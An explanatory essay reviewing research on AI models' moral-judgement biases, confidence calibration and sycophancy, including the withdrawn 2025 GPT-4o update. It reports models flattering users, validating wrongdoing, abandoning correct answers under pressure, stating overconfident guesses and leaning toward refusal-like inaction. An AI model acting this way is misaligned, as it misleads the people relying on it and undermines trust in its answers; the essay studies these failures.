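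*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Thirteen dilemmas set a moral rule against the greater good, in cases such as assisted suicide or whistleblowing, and the models endorsed inaction more strongly than people did. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, and the models were more altruistic than people.

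Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, had similar results. One used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

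Omission bias is an error only on some moral views. A strict utilitarian, who judges options only by their results, must treat harm caused by acting the same as equal harm caused by not acting. Many other people, and many legal systems, hold that killing is worse than letting die. A model that leans toward inaction may have learned that view or a cautious version of it, which it could do without feeling guilt.

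Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" even when a question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite choice, a tendency that no moral view can justify. For example, these models tended to answer "no" when asked whether someone should leave an important call to help their roommate, and "no" again when asked whether the person should stay on the call. The average difference between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models. Cheung and colleagues think that both this bias and the models' omission bias probably come from post-training.

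How a question is posed still affects newer models' answers, though not always in the same direction. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models in about 1.35 million trials. When a question ends with "yes or no", a model that favours "no" looks the same as one that favours the last option. Huang separated the two biases by reversing the order of the options, and also replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B.

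Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off had the strongest bias, at 0.91 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this and the last position for 0.21. With neutral labels, it had no clear preference for agreeing or disagreeing. GPT-5.6-Luna with its reasoning off seemed almost unbiased on the yes-or-no questions, but with neutral labels it favored the affirmative answer by 0.42, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Huang found at least one such effect in every model at every setting. Longer reasoning often reduced the effects of word and position, but not in every model.

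These effects were largest where a model was nearly undecided and almost vanished where it clearly favoured one side. Huang also let most of the models answer in their own words and had other models classify the decisions. Of these answers, 97.5% clearly committed to one course of action, and their typical correlation with numerical ratings the same models had given separately was 0.87. So the models had fairly stable moral judgements, which the yes-or-no format distorted.

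People's moral judgements also shift with order and wording, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether these effects are larger in models. Cheung and colleagues' 2025 comparison suggests that they were larger in models for the yes-or-no questions it used. But fear or guilt wouldn't explain a tendency to choose "no" or the last option on a list, even in people.

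## Do AI models know how likely they are to be right?

When researchers put thousands of questions to eleven AI models from 2024 and 2025, the models' average confidence in their answers was 88%, but only 79% of the answers were right. The models were most overconfident on hard questions, as people are. Pride is an obvious explanation for overconfidence, but it wouldn't explain these results if the models have no self-esteem to protect.

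### Measuring calibration

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. A single wrong answer at 90% confidence doesn't show poor calibration, because even a well-calibrated model should get about one in ten such answers wrong.

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

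expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 35 right, and gives another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. Its accuracy in the first bin is 70%, which is 20 points below its stated confidence. Its accuracy in the second bin is 60%, which matches its stated confidence. Each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

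Because the formula ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy in each bin, researchers also measure overconfidence, which is average confidence minus overall accuracy. In the example, that is 75% − 65%, or 10 percentage points. If 40 of the less confident answers had been right instead of 30, the calibration error would have risen to 0.20, but overconfidence would have been zero because confidence that was too high in one bin would have offset confidence that was too low in the other.

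A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that gets 65% of questions right and reports 65% confidence every time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

The psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence in 2008. *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, *overplacement* is wrongly thinking you did better than other people, and *overprecision* is being too certain that you know the truth. A student who is sure she failed an exam she passed underestimates herself but is still too certain.

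Moore also worked on the test of eleven models. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that asking "How sure are you that this answer is correct?" can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too certain of an answer is the same as overrating your chance of being right. Most tests of AI models ask this kind of question. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* describes a newer study by Moore that measures all three kinds of overconfidence in both people and models. They guess how others answered a survey, then estimate their own and others' scores.

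### How well people do

Tversky and Kahneman describe a test in which people give a range for an unknown quantity, such as the value of a stock index. They choose the range so that the true value has a 1% chance of falling below it and a 1% chance of falling above it. The true value should therefore fall outside the range 2% of the time, but in most studies it fell outside much more often. Both experts and novices made this error, and rewarding people for good calibration didn't eliminate it.

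One of their experiments suggests that pride isn't the main cause. For 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named a value they thought had a 90% chance of being above the truth, or of being below it. A second group saw the first group's median answers and estimated the odds that each was above or below the truth. If both groups had been free of bias, the second would have answered 9 to 1. Their median answer was 3 to 1, or 75%. A comparison with the true values showed that the first group was too certain and the second was not certain enough.

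Anchoring explains why people are overconfident when they name a value and underconfident when they name the odds, if those naming a value started from their best guess, those naming the odds started from even odds, and both groups adjusted too little. It is hard to see why pride would cause both errors.

People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the *hard-easy effect*. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when questions get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy does. Some psychologists instead explain overconfidence by motives such as wanting to feel better than average.

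For example, someone's confidence might match their accuracy at 75% but change only half as much as their accuracy does. On an easy test where they get 95% right, they would be 85% sure, 10 points too low. On a hard test where they get 35% right, they would be 55% sure, 20 points too high. This would happen to any system whose confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, whether or not it has feelings.

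### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The easiest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it for a percentage. Any chatbot can be asked, but earlier research found that models usually give numbers between 80% and 100%.

Researchers can instead look at the probability the model assigns internally to its answer, such as the probability that the next piece of text is "C" on a multiple-choice question. Outsiders often can't see these probabilities in commercial models. They are also misleading if the model has written out its reasoning first. A model that has just written "therefore the answer should be C" will give "C" a very high probability, however weak the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues had this problem with the three models whose internal probabilities they could compare with stated confidence. The two measures were about equally well calibrated, with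 stated confidence often slightly better.

The third way is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. Someone who saw only one of these answers might believe it, but the disagreement between them makes it clear that the model was guessing.

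When a model is asked the same question several times, differing answers are stronger evidence that it's guessing than matching answers are that it's right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Repeating a question detects noise but not bias, as those terms were used for the two judges.

### Confidence that hardly responds to difficulty

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones, but their confidence varied even less with difficulty than people's did. Claude, for example, got 90% of the high school biology questions right and 29% of the expert physics questions. When it gave a confidence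 figure with each answer, its calibration error rose from 2 points to 56, roughly as expected if its confidence had barely changed.

The human results came from Moore and Healy's original experiment. Its questions weren't available, so the models answered different ones, which makes the size of the difference between people and models uncertain. But the models' flat confidence would be a problem even if people's were just as flat, because users most need a warning when a question is too hard for the model.

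Xu and colleagues also asked the models to answer as various kinds of people. All three were more confident in the role of an expert and less confident as a "layman", although their accuracy hardly changed. Llama and Claude were also less confident when playing a woman than when playing a man, while GPT-4o showed almost no difference. The models seem to have adjusted their confidence to fit a stereotype of the person they were playing, so at least in role-play, a model's stated confidence can have little connection to how many answers it will get right.

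Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. They give the model a person's sex and the age they have already reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. It is easy to get within 20 years for a man who has already reached 80, and very hard to get within one year for someone whose age could be anything.

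When the guess had to be within one year, the eleven models' average estimate of their chance of being right was 34.2%, and the actual chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average estimate was 80.5%, and the actual chance was 92.0%. This pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect. The subject matter can't explain it here, because the question is the same apart from the numbers.

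The models differed widely. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, was 80% confident on average, but its real chance of being right was 53%. Its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every point of added difficulty, which means its confidence stayed about the same however hard the question was. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence and real chance of being right were both between 53% and 54%. The five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

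The models also tended to give round numbers, as people do. On LifeEval, 91% of the confidence figures from models without reasoning training were multiples of 5%, and several models gave only such figures.

The other question sets showed a similar pattern, which matters because LifeEval is an unusual task and the models may have seen the life tables in training. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. All but the smallest Llama model were underconfident on school science and reading questions. The overall figures of 88% confidence and 79% accuracy therefore depend on how many hard questions the researchers included. With enough easy ones, the average overconfidence would have been zero, even with the models still badly overconfident on the hard ones.

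### Confident words

Most users never ask for a percentage, so they have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied such wording in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted three models to answer multiple-choice questions and include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" with each answer, then sorted the phrases by how certain they sounded.

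Averaged over the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. These rates partly reflect how often each model was wrong in general. In English, GPT-4o got about 19% of all questions wrong but only 11% of those it answered in strong words, so its strongly worded answers were somewhat more likely to be right. Llama 3.1 70B got about 33% of all the English questions wrong and 36% of those it answered in strong words, so its answers were no more likely to be right when it used words like "definitely".

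The researchers then showed bilingual participants hard geography questions, each with only the start of an AI's answer. The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied on about 65% of the answers that began with strong wording. The researchers multiplied this figure by the error rates to estimate how often a person would rely on a wrong answer. The result was almost 10% of the time for GPT-4o's strongly worded answers and about 40% for the smallest Llama model's. The estimate assumes that people are as likely to rely on wrong answers as on right ones. That is plausible when they don't know the subject, but people often know enough to spot some mistakes.

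More cautious wording doesn't necessarily make people rely on a model less. GPT-4o hedged most of its answers in Japanese, but participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, probably because hedging is normal in polite Japanese. Earlier research also found that people rely on answers that express no level of confidence even more than on confidently worded ones. Models usually leave out their confidence unless asked to express it.

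### Forecasts in 2026

The newest models haven't all taken the same calibration tests, but many have competed in forecasting tournaments, where the questions are about future events, so the answers can't be in the training data. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

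This rule penalizes overconfidence. If events happen 80% of the time, someone who forecasts 80% for each will receive an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16. Someone who forecasts 99% will average about 0.196. But forecasters can also improve their score by getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so a good score doesn't prove good calibration.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, while superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, had 0.081 (lower is better). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI models had probably caught up.

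The forecasting site Metaculus compares teams of AI bots with teams of professional forecasters, using a different scoring rule that also penalizes misplaced certainty. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that their lead was only 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant. The bot team in that comparison consisted of the ten best of 274 bots. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

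The best systems of 2026 must be able to produce reasonable probabilities, because a bot as overconfident as Claude Haiku 3 was on LifeEval could hardly have matched the professionals. But the models inside these systems may not be well calibrated themselves. Developers enter their own bots in these tournaments and compete for prizes, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. A developer could combine or adjust a model's forecasts before submitting them, whereas a user who asks a chatbot a question usually gets a single, unadjusted answer.

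### How training produces overconfidence

Tversky and Kahneman thought people stay badly calibrated partly because they rarely count how many of the events they thought were, say, 80% likely came true, even though they find out whether each one happened.

Pretraining scores a model in a similar way. After each prediction, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If "A" is the right continuation 70% of the time and "B" is right 30% of the time, a model that gives "A" a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for a model that gives it 70%. Over billions of predictions, training pushes the model toward the true frequency. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that this is why pretrained models tend to be well calibrated.

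A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the calendar, its probabilities are reasonable, but any date it gives will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers therefore have a good reason to train the model further to say "I don't know" in such cases.

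Post-training can damage a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's internal probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards.

The charts don't show which part of the training made the model's confidence less accurate. One likely cause is that the people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains. A model trained on their ratings can earn more reward by sounding sure than by admitting that it doesn't know. Michael and colleagues suspect the same. If they are right, human feelings about confident speakers may contribute to the problem even if the model has no feelings of its own.

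Another likely cause is the way developers grade their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of an answer therefore scores 0.6 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Guessing is the better strategy even at 1% confidence, because wrong answers lose no points. Students graded this way also learn not to leave blanks in exams.

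Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. A developer who wants to rank high on leaderboards therefore has an incentive to build a model that guesses, even if users would prefer one that didn't.

They propose adding a penalty for wrong answers and stating it in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth, on average,

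p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, which doesn't fit its own formula.) The model that was 60% sure would now expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from guessing, so "I don't know" becomes the better answer. Several exams for people have worked this way, including older versions of the American SAT.

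The arithmetic is correct, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train two models under different grading rules to measure the penalty's effect. Their argument explains well why a model would guess a birthday. It is less clear why the same model would state 90% confidence when asked for a number, since right-or-wrong grading doesn't score that number. The raters' preference for confident answers seems a better explanation for the stated confidence.

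### What reduces the error

Xu and colleagues found that they could improve a model's calibration by changing how they asked. In their method, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly. It answers them in a separate prompt. The table shows the calibration error for this method and four others, in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level.

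| Method | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and state confidence | 27.0 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| Give several guesses, each with a probability | 17.2 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
| Answer three times and combine the results | 34.4 | 40.4 | 29.0 |
| Answer ten questions, then estimate how many were right | 24.7 | 38.7 | 17.9 |
| Estimate how many of ten it could answer, without answering | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 |

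Estimating without answering had the lowest error for all three models. It cut Claude's error by 58% compared with the first method in the table. Xu and colleagues attribute this reduction to GPT-4o, but their figures for the individual subjects show it was Claude's. For Llama, using the probability the model assigned internally to its answer worked nearly as well, with an error of 16.7 points.

Comparing the last two rows is the most informative, because both involve asking the model about ten questions at once and they differ mainly in whether it has already answered them. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging it, so the model falls back on a standard level of confidence. Another possible explanation is that a model gives high confidence to whatever it has just written. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

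The method worked on open-ended questions too. On 100 hard factual questions, GPT-4o was 87% confident on average when it gave its answers and confidence together, but it got only 31% right. When it estimated its score separately, it was 25% confident on average and got 36% right, so it went from extremely overconfident to mildly underconfident.

On easy questions, that shift toward lower confidence makes calibration worse. Llama's calibration error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points on college biology, where it got 90% of the questions right. A developer would therefore have to know in advance that the questions were hard, which is part of what the confidence estimate was meant to show. A model's estimate that it will get six out of ten questions right also doesn't identify which four answers the user should check.

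## Why do AI models agree with the people they talk to?

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on the user's opinion of that answer. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) asked 22 models the same 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice. The second time, they added a false claim from a supposed expert, such as a physician who was sure that option B was correct. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 72% of the questions right without the claim and 18% with it. The probability it assigned to the right option fell by 0.51 on average, and the probability it assigned to the expert's wrong option rose by 0.69.

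*Sycophancy* is shifting an answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear, without good reason. If a colleague did this, most people would assume they wanted to be liked or feared arguments. The usual explanation for AI models is that their training rewards agreement, although newer evidence makes it less clear which part of the training causes sycophancy.

### When agreeing is a mistake

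Researchers use the word for several kinds of behaviour, each of which has a reasonable counterpart.

| Behaviour | Sycophantic example | Reasonable example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up an answer under pushback | The user says "I don't think so", and the model drops a correct answer | The user points out a slip in the arithmetic, and the model fixes it |
| Matching a stated opinion | The model supports a tax cut when talking to a conservative and opposes it when talking to a socialist | The model recommends different holidays to people with different tastes |
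| Accepting a false premise | The user asks why Einstein failed maths at school, and the model lists reasons | The user asks what would happen if the Moon vanished, and the model plays along |
| Excessive validation | The model tells someone who lied to their partner that they did nothing wrong | The model tells someone whose father has died that it's natural to be upset |

Pushback is the hardest of these to judge, because a user's disagreement is some evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and users object to 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection lowers the probability that the answer is right from 80% to 44% (0.08 / 0.18), so the model should now doubt it. If the model had been 99% sure, the same objection would have left it 95% sure, and it should have kept its answer. Repeating the objection more forcefully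 adds very little evidence, so a model that holds out twice and gives in the third time has probably made an error.

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a test in which the user is always wrong. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* therefore also measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

Experts often disagree about when an AI's agreement with a user becomes sycophancy. Schessl (2026), in *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading*, cites a survey in which 94.3% of experts called AI sycophancy a problem. But when they rated particular cases, their agreement was only 0.184 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

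### How often models do it

In the *PARROT* test, GPT-4 adopted the expert's wrong answer 80% of the time and the smallest Qwen 2.5 model did so 94% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-5. GPT-4 switched from a right answer on 54% of the questions and from a different wrong answer on 17%. Not all of these switches were sycophancy, since a model that doesn't have the right answer arguably should follow a physician's.

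Schessl analysed conversations in which users kept insisting on a false premise over five turns. The 17 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, went along with the premise at some point in 65.9% of conversations. This figure is uncertain because an AI judge decided what counted as going along, and a second AI judge often disagreed with the first.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice written by people, using 3,027 open-ended questions about things like relationships. The models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of answers, compared with 22% for people. They accepted the user's framing of the situation in 88%, compared with 60%, and avoided giving clear guidance in 84%, compared with 21%. GPT-4o scored the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human experts on at least 83% of a sample.

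These differences show that the models are gentler than people who give advice online, but that group is a harsh standard for comparison. A kind word before the advice isn't an error, and Cheng and colleagues don't settle how a model should behave.

Their other test provides stronger evidence. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, choosing posts where readers had sided with the poster. They then had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. Someone who sided with the original poster should blame the narrator of the retelling. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they weren't at fault. This shows that "you're not at fault" from these models is weak evidence that a user behaved well. It doesn't prove that the models favoured whoever was talking, because a model that is lenient with everyone would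 give the same answers.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how far a model's answers move when the user leans one way or the other. They appended a remark to each question, such as "I think maybe it's A" or "I think it's not A", and calculated

S = log₁₀ [ share of A answers when nudged toward A / share of A answers when nudged away from A ]

S is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the shares of A answers a model gives after two different remarks, with a tiny constant added to both shares to avoid dividing by zero. If a model answers A 80% of the time after one remark and 40% after the other, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A model that ignores the remarks scores 0.

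One study tested six models on 500 moral conflicts from Reddit, 500 pairs of answers to compare, and 500 contested debate questions. On the moral conflicts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. Mistral's score means that it was roughly three times as likely to give a verdict when nudged toward it. On the debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against the user. More confident remarks generally had a larger effect, and confident commands had the largest.

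The highest scores exaggerate the problem. Mistral reached 5.97 for one type of remark when comparing answers, which is only possible if it almost never chose A after being nudged away from it. The score then depends mainly on the tiny constant, and one such value can raise an average a lot. Giving a confident person's opinion a little weight may also be reasonable, so a score slightly above zero isn't necessarily an error.

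*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree when it should have corrected or questioned the user. The models wrongly agreed between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, with some Claude models near the bottom. A language model therefore doesn't have to be seriously sycophantic, at least in single replies to this kind of message. Models released since then may have different rates.

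### The usual explanation

According to *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced sycophancy to AI research in 2022 as a bias that comes from training on human feedback. In the 2022 test, the user gives a short autobiography that reveals their views, then asks a question about politics, philosophy or language technology that has two possible answers. The models tended to choose the answer that fitted the user's views.

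The explanation has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Other things being equal, they tend to prefer the one that agrees with them.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these preferences. It learns to give agreeable answers slightly higher scores.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to produce answers that score higher, which makes it more agreeable.

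Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the preference in step 1. They described the answers in one of Anthropic's preference datasets by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and measured how well each feature predicted people's choices. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices in data held back for checking. According to Celebi and colleagues' summary, matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be chosen, and optimising answers to fit the preferences strengthened the tendency to agree.

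A preference that small can still have a large effect. Imagine two equally good answers, one of which agrees with the user, and suppose that raters choose the agreeable one 56% of the time. A standard reward model represents this as a difference in score of d = ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant toward the higher score, while a penalty of strength β keeps it from moving too far from where it started. In the usual version of this method, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

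e^(d/β)

With β = 1, an assistant that used to agree half the time would agree 56% of the time, the same rate at which the raters preferred agreement. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the odds of agreeing go up by a factor of 11, so the assistant would agree 92% of the time even though the raters only slightly preferred agreement.

Experiments on users support the first step. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or didn't, and another 804 read either kind of answer to an imagined conflict. In both experiments, people who got sycophantic answers rated them about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. They were also more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In *Mind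 the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who discussed their opinions with an AI rated an objective version 0.78 points lower for respect than the ordinary version, on a five-point scale.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

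The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

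The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. It has since said it will add such tests and hold back a release over problems like this, even when the numbers look good.

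This is the best-known real case in which user approval apparently made a model more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and called its own explanation an early assessment.

### Are the raters really to blame?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked how much people prefer agreeable answers in three large sets of human comparisons. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, equally agreeable, or less agreeable.

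| Dataset | Who did the comparing | More | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and note that it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, as when the user has made a true factual claim. But excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. By the arithmetic above, 59% could be more than enough to make a model sycophantic. For false or indefensible claims about morality or relationships, agreeable answers led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment, so it seems to matter a great deal who rates the answers and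 what they are asked to judge. The researchers didn't train models on the three datasets, which would have shown directly how much sycophancy each produces.

Developers now often have an AI model rate answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for 20 values, picked because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. The prompt never mentioned sycophancy, but the criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria and on its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time with the agreeable criteria and 36.9% with their opposites. This 3-point gap was up from 0.3 points at step 10 and still growing, as the amplification story predicts. But the model also agreed inappropriately 37.9%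 of the time with neutral criteria, so most of its sycophancy must have come from somewhere else.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause of sycophancy other than preference training. They studied three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses at each stage. "Imitation" is the training on selected examples that comes before preference training.

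| Test | Model | After pretraining | After imitation | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Matches the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
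| Validates or doesn't challenge the user | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The models already matched the user's opinion more than 70% of the time after pretraining, where 50% would be neutral. This may be because a document that opens with someone's views tends to continue with similar ones. Validation rose most when the models learned to imitate selected answers. The largest late increase, in OLMo 3's opinion matching, came after training on preferences had ended, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check and so doesn't involve raters who might want agreement.

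The scores after pretraining are the least reliable, because models at that stage often produce garbled replies. A bigger problem for the paper's conclusion is that larger AI models, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of the answers that these three learned to imitate. The small models could have picked up agreeableness that human raters had rewarded in the larger ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and can't rule it out. They also found that the preferred answers in all three models' preference data expressed more sycophancy, by an internal measure, than the rejected ones.

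AI models are probably sycophantic partly because they are trained to win human approval and partly because they imitate agreeable text, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in a leading model.

### What the model knows about the user

The same model can be more sycophantic in one conversation than in another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user in front of each message, much as assistants with a memory feature do. Inappropriate agreement went up in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and maths slightly reduced agreement, so longer prompts alone don't explain the effect.

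The product may also affect how often a model agrees with people. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the chat apps that most people use with the interface that developers and researchers use, and finds different rates of social sycophancy. Most published tests use the developers' interface.

A model that tends to agree with users might pick up their bad reasoning along with their opinions. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested this on eight models, mostly from 2024, using Malberg and colleagues' paired questions for nine biases. Each question came after a user message that showed one of the biases, after a neutral message, or with no message before it.

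Six of the eight models were more biased after a biased message than after none, but a neutral message usually had at least as large an effect. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 0.350 with no message, 0.401 after a biased one and 0.436 after a neutral one, on a scale where 0 means no bias. A message that showed a particular bias, such as anchoring, also didn't make the model especially prone to that bias. The models seem to have become more biased because they were in a conversation, and there is little sign that they adopted the user's bias.

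### Asking for the opposite answer

Bhalla and Gligorić tried telling models not to be sycophantic when answering the debate questions. This made Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus somewhat less sycophantic, but Llama 4 Scout more so. The instruction helped least when the user sounded most certain.

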